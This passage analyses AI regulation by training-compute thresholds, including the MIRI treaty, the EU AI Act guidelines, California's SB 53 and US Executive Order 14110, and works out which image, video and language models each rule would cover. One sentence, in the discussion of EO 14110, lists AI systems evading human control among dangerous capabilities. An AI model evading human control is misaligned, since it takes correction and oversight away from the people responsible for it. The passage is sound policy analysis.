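Some researchers want governments to agree on a worldwide ceiling for AI computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty in 2025. MIRI expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and allow those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ only under supervision. It would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into registered, monitored facilities. BIS's threshold for rented computing is 47 times the treaty's 16-H100 limit.

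The cap counts compute the same way for text and video. By the usual approximation, $10^{24}$ FLOP would train a 30-billion-parameter language model on about 5.6 trillion tokens. Training a video generator the size of Movie Gen on one clip of the maximum length takes about $3.3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, so $10^{24}$ FLOP would be enough for about 31 million such clips. If Alibaba's chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, training Z-Image used about $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and would have been legal only under supervision.

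ByteDance's ContentV would also have needed supervision. Its 256 Chinese accelerators have the arithmetic speed of about 83 H100s, more than five times the limit for an unregistered cluster. Assuming the same 40% utilisation, its four weeks of training took about $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Both projects are fairly modest by industry standards, and nobody has suggested that either model could take power from humans.

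The draft treaty allows exceptions. The international body that runs the treaty could permit work in fields such as self-driving cars and medicine if its head considered them safe. Work that isn't AI could continue, although a large cluster of AI chips would still need monitoring to confirm what it was doing. The exceptions depend on the field of use, so an image generator isn't exempt merely because it makes images. It might qualify as part of a medical project, for example by producing artificial scans to train a diagnostic system. Officials would then have to consider what else the model could do.

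In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes much higher caps: $10^{27}$ FLOP for training and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second for running a system. The training cap would not affect today's image generators, since Z-Image used about two thousand times less compute. The second cap is unusual because it also covers finished models. About 100,000 H100s would reach it at their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. A single copy of a chatbot or an image generator uses far less, so a service with many users would come near the cap only if regulators counted all of its copies as one system.

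### The case for a broad limit

Supporters can answer that such a limit is broad on purpose. Image and language models share hardware and methods, so a company could build a cluster for an exempt video model and then train a language model on it. People who fear any route to superhuman AI, or who want China to have less computing power for any purpose, would see an exemption for image generators as a loophole. They therefore accept that the limit also burdens image companies.

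They can also point out that enforcing a cap requires no judgement about models. An inspector who counts 758 H100s doesn't have to decide whether flow matching is a form of diffusion, or whether a generator that contains a language model is itself a language model. The count stays the same when a developer changes the model's design, and companies have less to dispute. Every exemption reduces this advantage. BIS's exemption for recommender systems already requires someone to check whether a retailer's software only ranks products or also writes about them.

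This seems to me the better of the two arguments, but the H20 shows its limits. BIS made no judgement about models when it chose its thresholds in 2023, yet the resulting chip was up to 28% faster than an H100 at writing replies in long conversations and almost seven times slower at making pictures. A rule that counts only arithmetic will favour text in this way, while one that counts only memory bandwidth will favour images. The 2026 terms for the H200 count both, which reduces the problem, but a regulator still has to choose the two thresholds, and they determine which work slows down most.

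## Training-compute thresholds and which models cross them

Export limits depend on a chip's speed, which affects image and language models differently. A training-compute threshold depends only on the total number of operations, whether they run on a few fast chips or many slow ones. According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models took similar amounts of training compute until 2020. Training compute for language models then grew much faster, and standalone vision models never caught up. A well-placed threshold could therefore cover the largest language models but not image generators, provided that developers and regulators agree on how to count operations.

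The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute under the EU's AI Act. A developer may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30%, and the Commission describes two methods.

### Counting from the chips

A developer that knows how long its chips ran can use

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U,$$

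where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is the running time in seconds, $H$ is one chip's peak speed, and $U$ is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reached on average.

For Z-Image, Alibaba reports 314,000 hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. At 40% utilisation, that comes to

$$314{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

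At 30%, the total is $3.4 \times 10^{23}$. The European Commission assumes 50% in its own examples, which would give $5.6 \times 10^{23}$.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers, but it makes no legal difference here. The EU's two thresholds are $10^{23}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP. Z-Image would fall below the first only if its chips averaged less than 9% of their peak speed, and it couldn't have reached the second even at full speed. *Z-Image* also breaks the hours down by stage. Alibaba spent 147,500 of them on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, so at 30% utilisation the model passed $10^{23}$ FLOP before it trained on any larger ones.

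The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, but the American export rules do not. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit can run twice as fast on an H100, so a developer that switches can reach the EU threshold in half the time. The switch does not change its chips' score under the export rules.

### Counting from the model

The second method needs no information about hardware. In training, each token takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network. Working out the corrections takes about four more. For a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, that gives

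$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D.$$

One of the European Commission's examples is a language model with 600 million parameters. Training it on 36 trillion tokens took $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is over the lower threshold, even though the model is a tenth of Z-Image's size.

The same method works for a video model, and *Movie Gen* lists how many examples Meta used at each stage. But the formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens in attention. With $S$ tokens per example and a network of $l$ layers, each $d$ numbers wide, attention adds about $12 \times S \times d \times l$ operations per token in training, three times the figure for a forward pass. For Movie Gen, $P$ is 30 billion, $l$ is 48 and $d$ is 6,144.

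| Stage | Examples | Tokens in each | $6PD$ | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small images | 1.94 billion | 256 | $0.09 \times 10^{24}$ | under $0.001 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Small video clips | 394.8 million | 8,192 | $0.58 \times 10^{24}$ | $0.09 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Large video clips | 73.8 million | 73,728 | $0.98 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.42 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Total | 2.41 billion | | $1.65 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.51 \times 10^{24}$ |

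The two parts add up to about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Large clips made up 3% of the examples and took three quarters of the compute.

This total is an overestimate because it treats every clip as full length. Meta sorted its clips by duration, and the shortest, of four to eight seconds, had half as many tokens as the longest. If every clip had been that short, the total would be about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the true figure for these stages lies between the two. Epoch AI puts Movie Gen's training compute at slightly under $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is considerably higher than this count but on the same side of the threshold.

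The European Commission recommends the short formula only for some large language models. In a footnote, it defines a model as "large" if its number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens it handles at once. For Movie Gen, that twelfth is 6,144, and the model passes easily with 30 billion parameters. But at full clip length, attention accounts for almost half its compute, which the test is supposed to rule out.

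The footnote seems to compare the wrong quantities. A transformer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, while the attention work per token grows with the width times the number of tokens. Attention's share of the compute therefore depends on the ratio of tokens to width. Movie Gen's width is exactly 6,144, so it would fail a test based on width.

A video developer that relied on the short formula could cross a threshold without noticing. If it calculated $5.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with Movie Gen's proportions, the true figure would be about $1.05 \times 10^{25}$. The error would far exceed the 30% margin, and the model would be over the EU's upper threshold.

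### The numbers in the laws

Lawmakers have mostly chosen from three powers of ten.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | $10^{23}$ | Suggests that a model is general-purpose, if it generates language, or images or video from text | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, test, report incidents and secure the model | Applies since August 2025 |
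| US Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$ | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | $10^{23}$ | The same reports | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Published safety information and incident reports, with further duties for developers with large revenues | In force since January 2026 |

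The Commission has been able to fine developers under the EU rules since August 2026. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The guidelines also set a relative threshold for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. A company generally becomes responsible as a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Z-Image that would be at least $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or about 80,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, which is far more than a hobbyist would use to teach the model a cartoon's drawing style.

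### Where the models fall

The table compares the training compute of image and language models with these thresholds. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3, the Llama and GPT models and Grok-3 come from Epoch AI, and those for the GPT models are rough. The figure for Qwen3-4B comes from applying the short formula to the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for the Qwen3 family.

| Model | Output | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed |
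|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Images | under $10^{23}$ | None |
| ContentV | Video | about $8 \times 10^{22}$ | None |
| Z-Image | Images | 3.4 to $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| Qwen3-4B | Text | $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| Movie Gen | Video | 1.2 to $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| Llama 3 70B | Text | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| GPT-4 | Text | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ |
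| GPT-4o | Text and images | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Text | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| Grok-3 | Text | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP. Thirty were language models or multimodal models built around one, and the other three, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, were video generators. None was a standalone image generator. Epoch AI also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models trained with this much compute and found none.

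The evidence on the three video generators is thin. Their developers haven't published enough to calculate their training compute, so Epoch AI reasoned that Sora and the Veo models produced better video than Movie Gen and that OpenAI and Google had more than enough chips. It marks all three as speculative. It lists the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance among 22 other models that it thinks fell short of the threshold, though it can't rule out that they crossed it.

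A model's quality is an unreliable guide to its training compute. Epoch AI notes that the image generator Recraft V3 ranked near the top of the leaderboards although its developer probably lacked the resources for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. A regulator is better placed than an outside researcher to know which models cross the EU's upper threshold, because their developers must notify the Commission.

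A threshold of $10^{26}$ operations covers the largest language models and exempts every standalone image generator by a wide margin, since Z-Image would need over 200 times its training compute to reach it. No threshold can cover image generators while exempting language models, because one low enough to cover Z-Image also covers the small language model Qwen3-4B and every large chatbot.

A training-compute threshold can cover language models and leave out image generators only when the two are separate models. GPT-4o has generated pictures as well as text since March 2025. Its training compute is $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which puts it over the EU's upper threshold whether a user asks for text or a picture. A similar picture from Z-Image would come from a model below that threshold.

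### What belongs in the total

Including the compute used to produce the captions and the prompt encoder can change an image or video generator's training-compute total more than any error in the formulas would.

The European Commission uses two definitions. For the $10^{23}$ test, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts. For the $10^{25}$ test, the developer must add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what goes into this cumulative total:

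| Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including any the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during training |
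| | Failed experiments, and repeated calculations that save memory |

Captions that a company generates and does not release are private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them counts toward the model's training compute, but it adds little. Meta used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for 70% of Movie Gen's captions and a 70-billion-parameter version for the rest. If each of 100 million clips took 5,000 tokens, mostly to represent the video frames, captioning used about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which is at most about 2% of Movie Gen's total.

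Training the captioning models took far more compute, about $7.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the two sizes of Llama 3 by Epoch AI's figures. Adding this to the upper estimate for Movie Gen gives $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, just over the EU threshold. The Commission doesn't mention captioning models by name, but they resemble the auxiliary models and imitated models that it excludes. Its rule on synthetic data covers only the compute used to generate the data. So Meta could fairly leave out the $7.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

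Prompt encoders are harder to classify. Qwen3-4B, which encodes prompts for Z-Image, took about twice as much compute to train as Z-Image itself, by the estimate in the table. Alibaba could argue that its model is only the denoising network and that the encoder is a separate program. A regulator could reply that the encoder's weights are existing weights that Alibaba built into its product. The regulator's case seems stronger, because the encoder runs every time someone requests an image, whereas an auxiliary model is no longer needed once training ends.

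The dispute makes no practical difference for Z-Image, since the combined total is only about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$, but it would matter to a company that used a much larger encoder. If a company trained a small image generator with Llama 3.1 405B as its text encoder, the encoder alone would put the product at nearly four times the upper threshold. The company would then have to assess systemic risks because of the encoder, even if the image generator itself had cost little to train.

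At the $10^{23}$ FLOP threshold, the narrower definition should exclude captioning and any encoder that the developer leaves unchanged. It is less clear whether the definition includes the compute used to train inherited weights. ByteDance built ContentV from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large using about $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP of additional training. Counting another $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP from the original image model's training would bring it to the threshold. That earlier training updated parameters that ContentV still contains, but the Commission states its rule on inherited weights only for the cumulative total. California's law is clearer because it counts both the original training run and later modifications.

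Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and at most about 14%, and that companies building on an existing model would otherwise have to keep recalculating its compute. Z-Image fits this range, with post-training taking 24,000 of its 314,000 GPU-hours, or 8%. But Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, before language-model developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model further after pre-training by rewarding good answers. Leaving that out now could understate a large language model's total by much more.

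### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler's first filter is meant to show regulators which developers may be building dangerous models and to make those developers invest in finding out what the models can do. Precautions can apply from the start if regulators can lift them when tests show they are unnecessary.

They also value the link between compute and cost. At 40% utilisation and the $2 an hour that Alibaba assumes, $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about $14 million and $10^{26}$ about $140 million, so a university laboratory is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident. A developer that deliberately cuts its training compute to stay below a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

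The argument is weaker for image and video generators. Training a language model with more compute lowers its error on text, which tends to improve its reasoning and programming, and some of those abilities could be dangerous. Lower error in a video generator makes its video more accurate. That can do harm too, but testing a $10^{25}$ FLOP model for hacking skills would be useless if it produced only ten-second clips. Heim and Koessler limit their case to general-purpose models and leave dangerous small models mainly to other laws.

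Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold over time. Heim and Koessler accept this but say the change is slow enough for regulators to adjust. They also point out that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. It isn't obvious which way regulators should adjust the threshold, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips bring more small developers above it, which is a reason to raise it.

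Compute thresholds no longer work for image generators because, as Z-Image's low cost shows, these models can be trained so efficiently. A threshold meant to catch models that make convincing fake photographs would have to be below $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and would then also cover a great many harmless language models.

Distillation lets a developer train a small model to imitate a large one, gaining some of its ability for a fraction of the compute. The European Commission excludes the larger model's training compute from the smaller model's total. A supporter of thresholds can reply that the larger model is itself over the threshold, so its developer has already had to examine the abilities it passes on. This reply works when both models come under the same law, but it is weaker when the larger model is never released or its developer is in a country without such rules.

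The compute counted for Z-Image-Turbo, a faster model that Alibaba trained to imitate Z-Image, depends on which weights it started from. All of the project's post-training took about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If Turbo started from Z-Image's finished weights, as is common with this technique, the rule on inherited weights adds the original training to its cumulative total. If Alibaba had instead trained a network from scratch to imitate Z-Image with the same compute, the total would have been below even $10^{23}$ FLOP, but the model would probably have been much worse.

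**Compute spent on answers.** Many language models write out reasoning before they reply, which improves their answers without further training. For this reason, Epoch AI didn't estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores. A model below the threshold could therefore match one above it by reasoning for longer. Heim and Koessler's design partly addresses this, because the threshold only selects models for examination and regulators can combine it with ability tests or a count of users. But models below the threshold would still go unexamined unless the second measure could select models independently.

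This last objection probably applies less to image generators. A user can ask for more denoising steps or generate twenty pictures and keep the best, but extra steps mostly make the picture cleaner rather than give the model new abilities.

### How many models will cross

A fixed compute threshold will cover more models each year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release, and 30% from 2027 onward. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest accounted for roughly 90%. The table gives the median number of models by the end of each year across 1,000 simulations,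 with the range that covered 90% of them.

| End of year | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within the predicted range. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The forecast for 2024 matched Epoch AI's count of 24 almost exactly, although they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

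Later counts are broadly consistent with the forecast. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models, already more than the low end of the forecast range for the end of that year. If all 22 uncertain models also belonged on the list, the count would be 55, well above the forecast median. The available count of models over the EU threshold in 2025 was therefore not much more precise than Kumar and Manning's forecast.

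Researchers can't properly test the figures for 2026 until the year is over and they have had time to document its models. A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projects about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios give about 10 and 80. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

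The database also leaves out many smaller models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, but only 156 were prominent enough for the notable-models list behind the forecasts. The EU's lower threshold therefore already covered hundreds of models, before exemptions. The count could be higher under a law that treated each fine-tuned version as a separate model, which Epoch AI doesn't do.

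Neither forecast separates image and video models from text models. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning wrote that it was unclear whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models would cover image and video generators. The Commission's guidelines that July largely settled this by including models that turn text into images or video. Video generators made up three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. If that share held, they would account for about 15 of the 165 models expected above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028.

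Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, if the upper estimate of Movie Gen's training compute is right, a successor would cross $10^{25}$ FLOP after about ten months. Z-Image's successors would need a little over two years, but Alibaba has been trying to reduce its costs.

Regulators could keep the number of covered models manageable by raising the threshold. Raising it from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ would cut the median forecast for the end of 2026 from 77 models to 24, and the exempted models would probably include most of the video generators. Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

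After Grok-3, a moving threshold of that kind would have been $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, at least 14 times Movie Gen's total. It would also have exempted GPT-4. As long as training compute grows faster for the largest language models than for standalone image and video generators, those generators would fall further below a moving threshold each year, regardless of what they could fake.

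## Legal definitions that add a category to the threshold

A compute threshold low enough to cover Z-Image also covers many language models. Lawmakers who want to regulate some kinds of model differently from others therefore have to add a second condition. This condition may concern the model's output, its training data, how general it is, or the size of its developer. The European Union has published the most detailed version, which explicitly names image and video generators.

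### The EU's test for a general-purpose model

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act doesn't say how many tasks make a wide range. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives developers a test that is easier to apply. A model should normally count as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

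- Its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP.
- It can generate language (as text or speech), or it can turn text into images or video.

Z-Image, Movie Gen, Qwen3-4B and every large chatbot pass the test, so it groups image generators with language models and separates both from other kinds of AI, such as weather models.

The Commission considers language the kind of output that gives a model the widest range of abilities, because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It accepts that image and video generators usually do fewer things, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content, which people can use for many distinct tasks.

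Some summaries of the test leave this part out. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, which appears to reproduce a Commission press release, mentions only models that generate language. A company selling an image generator could have concluded from it that the rules didn't apply to its product.

In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says developers of these models must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties but still need the copyright policy and the summary. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

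Treating image and language models alike makes sense for copyright, because photographers and novelists have much the same complaint. The test does very little about faked photographs, because even a perfect summary of Z-Image's training data from Alibaba would not make it any harder to fake a picture of a politician.

### From the April draft to the final text

Three months earlier, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) had proposed a threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP, a tenth of the final one, for any model that could generate "text and/or images". At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that much training on H100s costs about $14,000, and training to the final threshold costs about $140,000.

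The draft was also legally firmer, presuming that a model above the threshold was general-purpose unless its developer had evidence to the contrary, and that a model below it was not. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the final text has only "an indicative criterion". In the final text, the Commission also replaced "images" with "text-to-image" and added speech and text-to-video.

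It raised the number because several of the models behind the first figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, which had trained them purely for research. The European Commission decided that these were unrepresentative of models the Act should cover. It based the final threshold on eight models, seven of them language models and one an image diffusion model with a billion parameters. The image model's developer reported 200,000 hours on A100s. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes, that gives

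$$200{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 300 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \approx 1.08 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

At 45% utilisation the total would be $9.7 \times 10^{22}$, which is below the threshold. A small change in assumed utilisation, which outsiders can rarely check, therefore changes whether one of the Commission's own reference models meets the threshold.

Parameter count doesn't predict which side of the compute threshold a model falls on, either. The largest of the eight, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, took $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train and falls below the threshold, while the smallest, with 600 million, falls above it. The Act's preamble nevertheless suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, should count as general.

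The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* as an approved draft on 18 July 2025 and formally adopted them in November. On a separate page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission explains that the guidelines aren't legally binding but will guide its enforcement. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

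The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, lists eleven of the changes, but the list isn't complete. None of the eleven alters the definition of a general-purpose model or either compute threshold. The amendments include new bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. These bans depend on what a system produces and have no compute threshold.

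### Eight models outside the category

A model that meets both conditions of the test still isn't general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. The European Commission illustrates this exception with models that each took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, more than twice as much as Z-Image. A model that fails the test can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

| What the developer trained the model to do | Does it meet the two conditions? | Result |
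|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes, it generates text | Outside, too narrow |
| Read text aloud | Yes, it generates speech | Outside, too narrow |
| Increase the resolution of images | Yes, it "can generate images" | Outside, too narrow |
| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes, it "can generate images" | Outside, too narrow |
| Make music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, the songs contain speech | Outside, if it only makes music |
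| Make sound effects | Yes, it generates some poor speech | Outside, if it only makes sound effects |
| Play chess or video games | No | Outside |
| Model the weather or physical systems | No | Outside |

All eight are outside the category, even though it includes Z-Image, which used less than half the compute. Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, whether a model is included depends on a judgement about what counts as a task.

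Under a literal reading of the test, the upscaler should fail, as the weather model does. The second condition requires a model to turn text into images, but an upscaler turns a small image into a larger one. The April draft contained nearly the same example, which made sense there because the draft covered any model that could generate images. The Commission probably changed the condition and kept the old explanation. But the example about filling in missing parts of images is new in the final version and has the same flaw, so perhaps the Commission still reads the condition more broadly than it wrote it.

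The result is the same on either reading, but if an upscaler fails the test, its developer can start by assuming that the duties don't apply. If it passes, the developer has to rely on what the Commission describes as an exceptional case, and will want evidence that the model can do nothing but upscale.

The Commission treats making music as a narrow set of tasks. It treats making pictures as a wide range of tasks because pictures can vary so much. But a music generator can also produce varied work, such as a lullaby, a film score or an advertising jingle, and people use these for quite different purposes. One could defend the distinction by pointing out that image generators also produce diagrams, product designs and edited photographs, but the Commission doesn't explain when varied outputs count as different tasks. A company whose generator makes only portraits, or only cartoons, would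 have to guess whether its range of tasks is wide enough.

The exception also favours specialised tools, some of which are more worrying than general ones. A developer could spend $10^{24}$ FLOP training a model that only puts one person's face on another person's body. By the Commission's reasoning, this model would be too narrow for the category, while Z-Image, which can also generate other kinds of images, would be inside it. The exception does not suit copyright very well either, since a company could train an upscaler on as many photographs as an image generator uses without having to publish a summary of them.

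In April, the Commission suggested that a model trained only on computer code might also be too narrow. It dropped that example from the final version and added a footnote saying that "text" includes code. The change makes sense for anyone worried about automated hacking, because a model that only writes programs may be narrow but still very capable of harm.

### Movie Gen and its upsampler

Movie Gen shows how the test can divide two models with nearly the same design. Meta's main model produces video at about 768 by 768 pixels, and a second model, a spatial upsampler, enlarges it to 1080p. The upsampler is a 7-billion-parameter variant of the same transformer and also works by denoising, but it uses the low-resolution video as a guide.

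Suppose Meta offered both models in the EU and each had taken more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. The main model would be general-purpose because it turns text into video. The upsampler only makes videos sharper, so it would apparently fall outside the category, either because it fails the second condition or because it meets that condition but qualifies for the exception. Little in the chips, software or layers of the two networks would explain this difference.

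The upsampler's training complicates this result. Meta started with a model it had already trained to turn text into 1,024-pixel images, then retrained it on about 400,000 high-definition videos. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the text-to-image training was the main run, the upsampler is legally a late stage of the image generator, which may well have met both conditions.

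A lawyer for Meta could answer that the Act defines the category by what a model can do, and that the finished upsampler can do very little. This seems the better reading, particularly if Meta never released the image generator. But the Commission's upscaling example concerns a model trained "specifically" for that task, which isn't quite what Meta did.

The outcome could also depend on who does the retraining, even if the resulting weights are identical. If another company had used less than a third of the original compute to turn Meta's image generator into an upsampler, it generally wouldn't have become responsible as a provider.

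A company that sells the two models as one product gains almost nothing from the exception, because the product still contains the main model. The exception matters more to a company that sells only an upscaler, which can use the same chips, framework and network design as Meta without taking on the same duties.

### Video generators above the higher threshold

The EU AI Act's $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so a developer could train an upscaler with $10^{26}$ FLOP and have no obligations under it. The Act presumes that a text-to-video model above the threshold, as Google's Veo 3 may be, poses systemic risk. Its developer can contest this by showing that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

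The difficulty is deciding which models to compare a video generator with. It might be the best video generator in the world and still look weak beside the best language models, since it can't write a program or plan an experiment. The European Commission asks developers to describe the model's inputs and outputs when they contest the presumption, but doesn't specify which comparison to use.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria that the Commission uses when it designates a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. They include the state of the art for each type of input and output, which gives some support for comparing video generators with one another. They also include how many people and businesses use a model. The Commission could therefore designate a very popular image generator trained with far less than $10^{25}$ FLOP, though it would have to show that the model's capabilities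 or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### Sorting models by their training data

US Executive Order 14110, now revoked, had a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations that applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. The concern was that a fairly small biological model might help someone design a dangerous virus.

The lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it did not cover image generators. Z-Image used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, but it was trained on captioned pictures. The condition also excluded chatbots, since biological sequences make up at most a small part of their training data. It therefore excluded nearly every model it was not meant to cover.

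A legislator could copy this approach and set a low threshold for models trained primarily on images or video. Such a rule would cover Z-Image and Movie Gen but not Qwen3-4B, which was trained on text. It would separate these models more easily than any other condition considered so far.

It would work less well for a model that learns from both text and pictures, because "primarily" needs a unit. Suppose a developer trains one model on 10 trillion text tokens and 5 trillion image tokens. By tokens, two thirds of the data is text. But a text token stands for about 4 bytes, whereas a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes up 3.1 million bytes uncompressed and becomes 4,096 tokens:

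$$\frac{1{,}024 \times 1{,}024 \times 3}{4{,}096} = 768 \text{ bytes per image token}.$$

Measured in bytes, about 99% of the same data is images. Unless the law named a unit, a developer would choose the one that kept its model outside the definition. Even if the law did name one, the developer of an image generator could add text until images made up less than half of the data. If the unit were tokens, this would roughly double the cost of training, but it might also give the model a useful new ability.

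A rule about training data would also cover models that don't generate pictures. Hospitals use models that detect tumours in scans, and carmakers use models that recognise pedestrians, both trained mainly on images. This is less of a problem for biological sequences because few people outside biology train models on them. To exclude tumour detectors, the legislator would have to add that the model must generate images, and the condition on training data would then exclude few additional models.

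### Sorting models by generality

California's SB 53 applies to "foundation models", which are trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" when its training takes more than $10^{26}$ operations. The law doesn't mention text, images or any other type of output.

An image generator clearly meets the first condition if its developer collected pictures of every kind. It probably meets the third, since people adapt image generators to product design, medical illustration and photo editing. The second is open to argument, because a court could find either that the ability to draw anything makes a model's output general or that output limited to pictures is too narrow.

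No court is likely to decide the question soon, because standalone image generators are far below $10^{26}$ FLOP. Video generators may raise it earlier. If Movie Gen took $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and training compute grew fourfold a year, a successor would exceed the threshold in 2027, about two and a half years after Movie Gen. Its developer would then have to publish safety information about catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a major cyberattack. A video generator contributes little to either risk, so most of the published information would be irrelevant.

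Executive Order 14110 had a longer definition, for "dual-use foundation models". It covered models with broad training data, a wide range of uses, at least tens of billions of parameters, and high performance, or the potential for it, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples of these tasks were making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to build, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control.

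Z-Image, with 6.15 billion parameters, would have been too small to meet this definition. Movie Gen had 30 billion, so only the condition about dangerous tasks could exclude it. That condition is closer than generality to what the government cared about, and it separates video generators from the most capable language models fairly well. However, nobody can be sure whether a model meets it before testing the model, whereas a developer knows the number of FLOP in advance. The government used the compute thresholds for its interim reporting rule, and they applied to any model.

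### Sorting models by the size of their developer

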